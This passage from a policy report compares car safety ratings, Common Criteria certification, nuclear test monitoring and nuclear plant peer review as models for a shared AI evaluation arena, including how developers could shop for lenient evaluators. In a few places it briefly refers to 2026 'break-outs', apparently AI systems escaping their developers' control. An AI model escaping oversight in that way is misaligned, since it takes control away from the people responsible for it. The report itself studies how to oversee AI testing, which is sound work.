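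Pedestrian scores improved markedly after 2009. That year the EU adopted a stricter law on pedestrian protection, and Euro NCAP added pedestrian results to its overall rating, so a carmaker that wanted five stars also had to protect pedestrians. Euro NCAP also made the targets easier to reach. Because these changes coincided, the scores can't show how much each contributed.

The current rules strengthen the link. A car that scores less than half marks for how well its front protects pedestrians and cyclists also loses 20 of the 100 points for avoiding crashes. From 2027, it would need almost full marks on everything else in the crash-avoidance stage to keep five stars.

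An arena could likewise give each AI model one overall grade and cap that grade if the model readily helps users harm other people. Customers who wanted a high grade for their own reasons would then push developers to protect outsiders too. This would work only if customers cared about the grade. Car buyers cared about star ratings because their own lives were at risk, but a company choosing an AI model to write software may care only about how well it does that.

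## Common Criteria certificates for secure products

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology, from firewalls to smart cards. The companies that make the products hire commercial laboratories to test them, whereas Euro NCAP, a central body, orders the tests for cars. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other governments accept under an arrangement called mutual recognition. An arena with testers in several countries would need a similar arrangement, or developers would have to repeat the same test in each country.

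*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the Common Criteria to a 1970 report for the US Defense Department that called for experts to inspect each computer system on behalf of the official responsible for it. Under the first standard that followed, the NSA evaluated products itself. The Common Criteria replaced that standard and moved the testing to commercial laboratories.

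### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to the US government. It first decides which parts of the product the evaluation will cover and lists their security functions in a document called a security target. The laboratory evaluating the firewall will check it only against this document.

The company may also claim to meet a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one kind of product. It then has to include those requirements in its security target.

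An assurance level, from 1 to 7, sets how deeply the laboratory examines the product. At level 1, the laboratory tests the functions and reads the instructions. Level 4 adds an independent search for obvious flaws, and at level 6 the product must resist highly capable attackers. At higher levels the laboratory scrutinizes the vendor's claims more closely, but those claims may be modest. Windows 2000 earned level 4 in an evaluation that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent.

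Next, the company chooses a laboratory and negotiates the fee. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Information Assurance* (2006) that American vendors could choose any of ten accredited laboratories. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the paperwork before testing could start.

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the laboratory's work from experience as an evaluator. The evaluators set up the firewall using the vendor's instructions. They offer it one encryption method at a time and compare what it accepts with the claims in the security target. They also give it invalid credentials to see whether it rejects them for the right reason. Finally, they search public sources for known flaws and try to exploit any that might apply.

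The laboratory sends its report to the national scheme, the body that certifies products. The American scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded in 1997. The scheme's reviewers, called validators, check the report and issue the certificate. The security target and a summary report become public, but the laboratory's full report doesn't.

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
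|---|---|---|
| Write the security target and other documents | The vendor, sometimes with a consultant | The vendor |
| Accredit the laboratory | A government programme | The laboratory, through fees |
| Test the product | The laboratory that the vendor chose | The vendor |
| Review the report and certify | The national scheme | The US government in 2006, though NIAP wanted to charge fees |
| Recognise the certificate | Other member countries | Nobody pays for a second evaluation |

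### One certificate, many countries

In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to accept each other's Common Criteria certificates up to level 4. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, nine that issued certificates and 13 that only accepted them. It now has more than 30. Mutual acceptance meant that a vendor could sell to all the member governments after one evaluation, and buyers could choose from 247 evaluated products. The standard also gave vendors and buyers a common vocabulary, so a buyer in Norway could understand each requirement in a Japanese security target.

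The members achieved this without a world regulator. The earlier arrangement, published on the Common Criteria Portal, says only that members "should" recognise each other's certificates, and lets them decline when national law requires it. Governments gave the certificates force through their own purchasing. Since July 2002, US policy has required evaluated products in systems that handle classified information or intelligence work. Ten of the agencies that GAO surveyed had also bought evaluated products for systems the policy didn't cover.

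NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly all the products they evaluated, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, and 11 said the certificates had helped them decide what to buy.

These are participants' own accounts, however, and GAO found that nobody had measured whether the programme worked. NIAP hadn't collected the laboratories' records of flaws and fixes, which were covered by confidentiality agreements with vendors. An arena could avoid this gap in the evidence by requiring every tester to report at least the number of flaws found and fixed.

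### Choosing what to test

When a laboratory found a flaw, the vendor could repair it or remove the affected function from the evaluation. A certificate could therefore be accurate about what it covered but omit the function that had failed.

A vendor can also narrow the evaluation by leaving some security functions to systems outside the product. For example, the security target may assume that a company's user directory checks passwords, so the laboratory doesn't test that function. Patel notes that each such assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little for the laboratory to examine. Buyers rarely check which functions the evaluation covered.

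Murdoch and colleagues give an example from a related American standard for encryption equipment. Banks used a device called the IBM 4758 to protect their encryption keys. Its hardware, which had sensors to detect tampering, unusual temperatures and X-rays, earned the standard's highest level. But the evaluation left out the software that controlled how staff could use the keys.

An attacker could make the device generate two short keys and find both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The software then let the attacker join them into one long key, because it didn't check that the two halves belonged together. The device would export its other long keys encrypted under this one, so the attacker could read them all. The attack didn't require touching the hardware that the laboratory had carefully tested.

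### Choosing who tests

A vendor that picks and pays its own laboratory has a reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. To guard against this, the Common Criteria requires laboratories to hold a licence, which they can lose, and has a government body make the final decision on each product. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that those standards had lost them business. Strict laboratories have an interest in saying so, but such losses would be expected given vendors' incentives.

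The same researchers also examined a terminal that had not had the government's review, the Ingenico i3300, on which shoppers entered their card PINs. The relevant protection profile required such terminals to detect or resist any device added to record PINs. The researchers showed that a criminal could tap PINs and card details just by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried them unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device. Criminals were already attacking the terminal in similar ways.

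The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and they were refused a copy of the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had certified it. APACS, which represented British banks on payments, ran the scheme and called its approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". Vendors still advertised them as certified, and Murdoch and colleagues complained that GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the Common Criteria, seemed uninterested in protecting the name.

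Patel mistakenly calls the terminal certified, an error that APACS's wording made easy to make. The case is therefore weak evidence against the full certification process. It is better evidence that a vendor-paid test may provide little assurance when nobody reviews it and the laboratory's name is secret. An arena would need to control who may use its name, and to publish a list of the results it endorses.

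### Flaws in certified products

Products that went through the full process have had serious flaws too. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used a program to match 5,356 current and archived certificates with a US database of known flaws. The program linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one flaw.

That share is probably too low, because the program could match only 684 certificates to products in the database. Of those, 53% had a known flaw, but this figure is probably too high, since products often enter such a database because somebody has found a flaw in them.

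About 41% of the flaws were public before the product received its certificate. The program ignored small differences between versions, so this figure may include flaws that vendors had already fixed.

Products with higher assurance levels did not have significantly fewer flaws, but their flaws tended to be less severe, though this link was modest (a rank correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be perfect). The deeper examination may have caught the worst flaws, or more careful vendors may have sought higher levels. Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of this analysis because the cards' makers seldom report flaws to the database.

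Another weakness was that countries accepted each other's certificates but had no reliable way to trace which certified products shared a component. In 2017 researchers discovered ROCA, a flaw in the software on Infineon's smart card chips that let an attacker work out a card's secret key. Laboratories had examined some of these chips at high assurance levels. In June an Austrian health provider's warning, which named two products with German certificates, went to all EU members. Estonia's identity cards had a French certificate and used a different chip with the same faulty software. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with those cards. An arena would face the same tracing problem when many products run on one AI model, so it would need a register of which products use which model.

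### Slow certificates and overworked reviewers

An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 agencies complained that the evaluated products weren't the latest versions. Seven couldn't find the kind of product they needed on the list.

Delay can also make a certified product less safe. When a vendor repairs a flaw, its customers have to choose between the repaired version, which has no certificate yet, and the certified version, which has a known flaw. Vendors can use a shorter procedure for minor changes, but it isn't always quick. Janovsky and colleagues found one such update that came three years after certification and repaired three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified.

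The government's reviewers were also overstretched, which made them a poor check on lenient laboratories. NIAP lost about ten validators in the 2005 financial year, and new ones needed one to two years of training. The number of products under evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006.

### How the schemes replied

The US committee that sets the buying policy said that a certificate shows only that a product met its vendor's claims, and doesn't by itself mean the product is secure. That is a fair account of the standard, but buyers must still read those claims in the security target and judge whether they are enough, which is much of the work they hoped to avoid.

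The Defense Department accepted GAO's criticism that nobody had measured the results. It said NIAP had begun to collect figures and was designing a report on every change a vendor made during an evaluation. The department was less willing to expand training for vendors, because money was short and NIST had withdrawn much of its support.

atsec (2006), an accredited laboratory, replied that its own evaluations already dealt with some of GAO's concerns. It had evaluations to sell, so independent figures would have been more persuasive. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic, made a narrower complaint in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). He thought the scheme was sound and had some benefit, but "it is not cost-effective".

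### The 2014 revision and the European scheme

The members later changed what they recognise. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* set out to make ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly raising their price or delaying them. Technical groups would write "collaborative" protection profiles so that laboratories in different countries could produce comparable and reproducible results.

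The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, the German scheme, it covers certificates that strictly follow a collaborative profile. For other products, it covers assurance only up to level 2, plus the vendor's procedures for repairing flaws. A vendor that wrote its own security target and earned level 4 could therefore no longer expect other members to recognise the assurance above level 2.

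The American scheme went further and dropped assurance levels. Every product in a category now has to match the same profile exactly, so a vendor can't leave out an inconvenient requirement, but it also gets no credit for exceeding the profile. When evaluators search for flaws, they assume an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge, although many buyers of certified products face more capable attackers.

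The European Union has since turned its members' older agreement into a common scheme, the EUCC. *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that countries could issue certificates from 27 February 2025 and that the French agency issued the first two. Thales, a French electronics and defence company, says the certificates last five years, subject to maintenance and surveillance.

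Accredited private companies can also certify products under the EUCC. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* announces such a certificate for a program that erases files. Private certifiers could relieve the shortage of government reviewers. But if vendors can choose among competing certifiers as well as laboratories, they may look for leniency in certification, the step meant to prevent it. That risk will depend largely on how closely national authorities supervise the certifiers.

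In a separate effort to reduce delay, France and Germany recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, which are based on evaluations of a set length. Their agreement, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, commits both countries to keeping their evaluations consistent and comparable.

### Did the reforms work?

Shared profiles have probably made it harder for vendors to choose a narrow target, since a vendor that claims a profile has to accept all its mandatory requirements. There is little evidence on whether certified products became more secure. Janovsky and colleagues combined certificates from before and after 2014, so their figures can't show whether the revision made a difference. The European scheme is too new to judge.

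Patel worked in an American laboratory from 2019 to 2021, after the reform, and still describes uneven testing. Evaluators can easily test how a device responds when their own computer connects to it. Making the device start a connection under controlled conditions is harder, so they tend to test those connections less thoroughly, and the certificate records both as a pass. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is. A better study would compare the flaws that laboratories missed in one kind of product, such as firewalls, before and after the reform.

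Neither reform addressed the other main weakness, because vendors still choose and pay their laboratories.

### Why the most lenient evaluator wins

Mutual recognition makes this weakness worse. Suppose four countries each have one evaluator of AI models and accept each other's results. All the numbers here are invented. The four evaluators would pass a dangerous model 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of the time, respectively, and each would pass a safe model 95% of the time. As in the first section's example, one model in ten is dangerous.

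| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model must pass all four tests | 0.4% | 81% | 0.05% |
| The arena assigns one evaluator at random | 30% | 95% | 3.4% |
| The developer chooses the most lenient | 60% | 95% | 6.6% |

Four separate tests look best on safety, but they cost four times as much and reject 19% of safe models. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators make independent mistakes. In practice they would make some of the same mistakes, so more dangerous models would pass than calculated.

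Mutual recognition lets a developer use one evaluator's certificate in all four countries. A lenient evaluator then endangers all of them, rather than mainly its own, and the weakest test becomes the standard everywhere. Even developers of safe models may choose the lenient evaluator if it is quicker or cheaper. Strict evaluators then lose income and come under pressure to relax their tests.

Random assignment removes that pressure, but a quarter of the models would still go to the lenient evaluator, so the arena must also test the evaluators. It could plant 20 flaws in each evaluator's ordinary work and investigate any evaluator that missed eight or more. The evaluators mustn't know which flaws are planted, or they could take extra care over them. An evaluator that misses 60% of flaws would be caught about 98% of the time, while one that misses 20% would be investigated needlessly about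 3% of the time. American laboratories already have to take proficiency tests for accreditation, but GAO notes that accreditation doesn't guarantee their performance.

Developers could pay into a common fund from which the arena pays the evaluators. A developer might reasonably object to an evaluator that also works for a rival, but it should have to give a reason and shouldn't get to name the replacement. Like the rules for stopping a test, these rules could go into the contract that developers sign when they join. But they work only if there are enough competent evaluators, who may be hard to find for frontier models. If only two can test for a particular danger, random assignment changes little, and the arena can hardly suspend either.

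The White House Accord, which lets each company pick its own examiner, has fewer safeguards than the Common Criteria had in 2006. The Accord doesn't require any public body to check the examiner's work or publish what the review covered.

Copying the Common Criteria's procedure would bring its delays too. A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration, and an evaluation that takes a year could outlast a frontier model's commercial life. Countries that want to recognise each other's AI tests would have to agree which changes to a model, its safeguards or its tools require a new test, and who rules on a developer's claim that a change is minor.

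## Nuclear test monitoring and peer review of nuclear plants

Countries that accept each other's Common Criteria certificates have to trust each other's judgement of a product. The global system for detecting nuclear tests requires less trust, because it gives every government the same measurements and lets each decide what they mean. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear power plants began letting each other's staff inspect their plants and judge them in private. Neither arrangement can license, forbid or fine.

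### How the monitoring system works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them haven't: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In the meantime, the monitoring system is run by a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is preparing to become. Its members are all the states that have signed the treaty, and CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts their number at 187.

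The full nuclear test monitoring system will have 321 stations, backed by 16 laboratories. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations met the CTBTO's specifications by the end of 2025.

| Kind of station | Planned | Certified | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | 155 | Waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear |
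| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The first three kinds can locate an explosion but can't prove that it was nuclear. That proof comes from radioactive particles or gases, if they escape from the ground and the wind carries them to a station.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A program there combines the signals into a list of events, and analysts check the list and issue a corrected version. The centre also marks events that appear to have non-nuclear causes, such as earthquakes, and scores how well each fits the criteria. Member states receive both the raw data and the centre's analysis.

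States are responsible for deciding whether a nuclear test took place. Under the treaty's protocol, the centre's work is "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" (CTBTO, 2023). A government can ask the centre to apply the government's own screening criteria or to analyse one event more closely, but the result counts as that government's product, not the centre's. Governments may also use their own satellites and sensors.

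A country with no seismologists can make little use of equal access to the data. Since 2022, a CTBTO programme has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre and has given equipment to 19. The AI institutes' Network has a similar problem, since a few members ran most of its tests.

### North Korea's six tests

The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The table shows four of them, using figures from CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* and, for the first two magnitudes, Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test* (2009).

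| Test | Magnitude | Stations that recorded it | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | More than 20 seismic | Found two weeks later, 7,500 km away |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | More than 60 seismic | None found |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | Found about 55 days later |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | More than 100 of all kinds | None found |

The other two tests were in January and September 2016. The 2006 result is impressive because only about 60% of the network was working at the time.

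CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) shows how the evidence improved after North Korea's largest nuclear test. The first automatic detection used 36 seismic stations, and members had an automatic analysis about an hour later. Two days later, analysts had narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. They also found that a second, much smaller event eight and a half minutes after the first was not an explosion, but probably the underground cavity collapsing.

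This record is weaker evidence that monitoring can detect secret tests, because North Korea announced every one of its explosions and by 2009 monitors knew where to look. A state that wanted to hide a test would make it smaller and try to muffle it.

The CTBTO also said that it could classify the 2017 explosion as nuclear only after detecting radioactivity, and it never detected any. The UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions, didn't wait for that proof and tightened its sanctions on North Korea eight days after the test. In 2006 it had acted within five days of North Korea's test, before the CTBTO had found radioactive gas.

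### A dispute the data couldn't settle

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, based the claim partly on a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away. He said the signal almost certainly came from a single explosion, and that China had muffled it by setting off the device in a large underground chamber. China called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own testing.

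If the two magnitudes are on the same scale, the waves were about 22 times smaller than those from North Korea's weakest test, since each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large. CTBTO (2026) says its system can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The system recorded two events that day, 12 seconds apart, both far below that level. Their coordinates in CTBTO (2026) are about 60 km apart, which doesn't fit well with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, though locations based on such faint signals may be rough. The organisation said it couldn't determine the cause from this data alone.

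JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese foreign policy institute, compares two CTBTO statements. On 6 February the organization's head, Robert Floyd, said that the stations had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test. He mentioned the two small events only on 17 February. The statements are consistent, but someone who read only the first could have thought the instruments had recorded nothing. An arena should report an inconclusive result as inconclusive from the start.

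Separating measurement from judgement meant that the accuser and the accused, both members, could examine the same recording without the CTBTO taking a side. If its staff had to vote on China's guilt, the losing government would have a strong reason to stop cooperating. But the separation also left China's guilt undecided. The treaty's remedy for an ambiguous signal is an on-site inspection, in which up to 40 people may search up to 1,000 square kilometres. Nobody can order one until the treaty is in force, which still requires ratification by China and the United States, among others.

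### Why states still pay

The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $139 million, counting one euro as one dollar, or about fourteen times what CAISI receives. Its members have provided about $3.1 billion since 1997, and around 80% of that has gone to verification. They pay because each gets data from the whole network for a fraction of the network's cost.

Some of that data comes from places a rival could not enter. According to the Washington Times (2007), American intelligence officials believed that, apart from seismic signals, only CTBTO stations could monitor possible testing in countries such as China and Iran. The organisation could build stations there because those countries had signed the treaty. This helps explain why the United States paid $19 million of the $105 million budget in fiscal year 2005, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999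 and President Bush opposed it. An article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that Americans are paying for a treaty they haven't ratified while also running their own stations. That is a fair complaint about how the costs are shared, but a recording from inside China is just as useful to the United States whether or not the United States ratifies the treaty.

Nuclear test monitoring data also have peaceful uses. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to use them for tsunami warnings, which gives governments with little interest in nuclear tests a reason to contribute.

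Governments also keep investing in their own methods. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect small nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). These methods make governments less dependent on the shared system and better able to check it.

Support for the system is less secure than its record suggests. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier. Much of the equipment is ageing, and the 2026 budget is frozen at the 2025 level. Host countries must pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. Two Indonesian stations resumed sending data in 2025 with help from Italy and the European Union (CTBTO, 2025).

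A host can also stop sending data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. The stations later resumed, but the gap had drawn attention because every member could see which stations were missing. An AI developer that withdraws from a test could draw suspicion in the same way if the arena published its list of requests.

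### Peer review after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. That crew had caught the problem in time, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

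That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such warnings and inspect plants. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant is a member. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), which draws heavily on interviews with people in the industry, explains why companies accepted inspection by their peers. Executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant, so even a careful company could lose its business because of another company's carelessness.

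INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some are INPO staff, and others work at other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks watching crews at work, interviewing staff and checking how the plant handles maintenance and past mistakes. The team then discusses its findings with the managers and the chief executive. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

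The public doesn't see these ratings, but other chief executives do, at a yearly meeting. According to Rees, the ratings get much of their influence from being shared with peers in this way. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face people who know that his plant puts theirs at risk. They are hard to fool with excuses because they run plants themselves.

### Insurance and the regulator behind it

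A bad rating can also cost a power company money. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry about $1 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a company that lost its cover could soon have trouble keeping its licence.

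The companies also share liability to the public. Under the federal Price–Anderson Act, each owner buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor.

Sharing the cost of accidents doesn't by itself make a company careful, and can make it less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 companies agree to split the cost of any accident equally. An accident would cost $2 billion, and one badly run plant has a 2% chance of having one each year. Better training would cost the plant's owner $10 million a year and halve that chance.

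| Who gains from the training | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| The plant's owner | 1% × $100 million = $1 million |
| The other 19 companies together | 1% × $1,900 million = $19 million |

The owner won't spend $10 million on training to save $1 million. But the other companies have $19 million a year at stake, so they have reason to inspect the plant and press for the training. If the insurer raises the owner's premium by $15 million after a bad inspection, the owner will want the training too. Shared liability gives companies a reason to police each other, but they still need access to each other's plants and a way to make carelessness expensive.

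Peer pressure was not always enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. Rees reports that INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's board that its leadership was at fault, and the chief executive and president soon left. The board took the problem seriously only once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power in the background.

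The regulator has also relied on INPO. In 1985 the NRC left the training of plant workers largely to INPO's accreditation programme. Five years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had told the NRC to issue binding requirements. The NRC then issued them, and INPO's programme continued, backed by a legal duty.

### Candour in exchange for secrecy

INPO's defenders say confidentiality makes people honest. An engineer who expects a report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has good reason to tell inspectors as little as possible. An inspector who works at another plant may also soften criticism that could hurt a colleague in public.

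This arrangement disadvantages people who live near a plant, since they can't learn its rating or judge whether INPO is too lenient. A consumer group tried to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily, and the court worried that the government would stop receiving such information if it couldn't keep the reports confidential.

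INPO's secrecy is easier to accept in the United States because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results. Residents have some independent evidence even though they can't see INPO's findings. If an AI arena kept all its findings confidential, the public would often have only the developers' own reports. It would be better to publish the main results and keep the underlying interviews and internal documents confidential.

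Secrecy also makes it hard to measure how much INPO has achieved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. But the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

INPO's reviews have missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

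### The world association and Fukushima

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989. It sends teams of peers to inspect plants and keeps their reports confidential. But its members don't share one regulator or insurer, so a company that ignores a bad review may face no consequences at home.

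The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 exposed this weakness. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) argues that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the Japanese regulator had fallen behind good international practice in preparing for tsunamis. A flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 had led European operators to strengthen their defences, and Japan could have learned the same lesson. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far higher than the plant could withstand, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the tsunami.

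The Japanese parliament's 2012 investigation report called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Japan therefore lacked the strong regulator that had made peer review effective at Peach Bottom.

WANO changed its rules in October 2011, when its members agreed that peers should review every plant at least once every four years and look more closely at emergency plans and some aspects of plant design. Earlier reviews had concentrated on how well people ran a plant, so a plant with a skilled crew could get good marks even if its sea wall was too low. The reforms improved what reviewers look at but gave WANO no power over an operator that disregards them.

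### Where AI differs

A nuclear explosion above a certain size sends waves across borders, and other countries can record them without permission. A dangerous AI model gives off no such signal, and from outside the data centre, a model that could plan a cyberattack looks much like one that writes advertisements. An arena therefore has to obtain access to each model, as would an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or any system for checking a US-China agreement.

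An arena could still separate measurement from judgement. For example, it could report that a model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, give members the logs and let each government decide whether that is too dangerous. A Chinese institute might then take part without accepting American conclusions about Chinese models. This would work best for tests with a definite answer. Some tests require judgement even to score the results, as when the Network's annotators disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor. In such cases, the arena could publish each institute's marks separately instead of combining them into one score.

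Commercial rivalry would make peer review harder in AI than in nuclear power. In the 1980s most American power companies had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another company was no commercial threat. Leading AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see a developer's most valuable secrets. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but acknowledged that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear operators and guard their technology more closely. Independent evaluators such as METR don't compete with developers, but an accident at one developer doesn't threaten their business as it would threaten another developer's.

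It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others. After Fukushima, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although none of them had had an accident. After an AI accident, customers could switch to a competitor the same day, so a rival might even gain. Events in the summer of 2026 offer evidence for both possibilities. The problems at Irregular affected tests for several developers, but Alabama's subpoena over the attack on Hugging Face went to OpenAI alone. A much worse accident might bring strict new laws for every developer, though a developer racing for a lead may not give that much weight today.

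Developers could create a common interest by contracting to form a mutual insurance fund whose premiums depended on the arena's results. The safest developers would have good reason to insist on thorough tests, since they would help pay for other members' accidents. But the riskiest developers would face the highest premiums and could choose not to join. American nuclear companies don't have that choice, because federal law requires them to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident.

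## Proposals of 2026, from shared standards to mandatory testing

The idea of a shared evaluation arena for AI predates the break-outs of 2026. In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and third-party evaluators to evaluate AI risks. They thought that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that testers divided the work badly and that the incentives were perverse. The consortium would have distributed the tests more sensibly and coordinated its members' response to an alarming result.

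By December 2026, developers and governments had proposed many variations on this idea. The mildest would only pool tools, while the strongest would let a public body stop a company from training a model.

### Common tools and standards

The Trusted AI Commons, which came out of the AI summit in India in February 2026, is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Its use is voluntary, and a bad result has no consequences.

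The Appia Foundation has a more ambitious plan, which is to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI helped to found it, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects, hosts it. A firm that builds medical software on another company's model could reuse an existing assessment of the model and pay only to have its own part assessed. This comes close to certification and, as with the Common Criteria, raises the question of who chooses the assessor. Reusing an assessment saves money, but any mistake in it would affect every product that relies on it.

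On 21 September OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* gives special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process and build on the existing AI institutes. The standards could cover how to measure automated research inside a company, which of that research should trigger human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

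OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into law. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as hoping for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The Network's members have been working towards much the same goal.

Common rules for disclosing incidents would be useful immediately, because after the summer's break-outs each developer decided for itself what to disclose. Measuring how much research a company's models do on their own is harder, because the evidence is in the company's internal records, which an institute can't see when it tests a finished model through an online service.

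OpenAI wants standards that favour no country, but it has also asked the United States to lead the effort to set them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company telling the American government that leading would determine whether AI "strengthens the networks that the United States and its allies already have". A government outside those networks could reasonably ask how neutral such standards would be.

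### Promises between companies

In July Altman proposed a forum with more leverage. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises his *Financial Times* article. In the forum, governments and independent experts would set standards and analyse AI's capabilities and risks. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules.

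So a member that broke the rules could lose access to the best models. That would be a real penalty for a country with no frontier developer, but a weak one for China, which builds its own models. It would also do little to restrain the American companies that own the technology. Altman wants the forum to govern them too, but SiliconANGLE rightly points out that enforcement is unresolved, since outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the G7 countries should accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

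The White House Accord, the September agreement under which companies choose their own outside examiners, also requires no report to a regulator and sets no deadline for one, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

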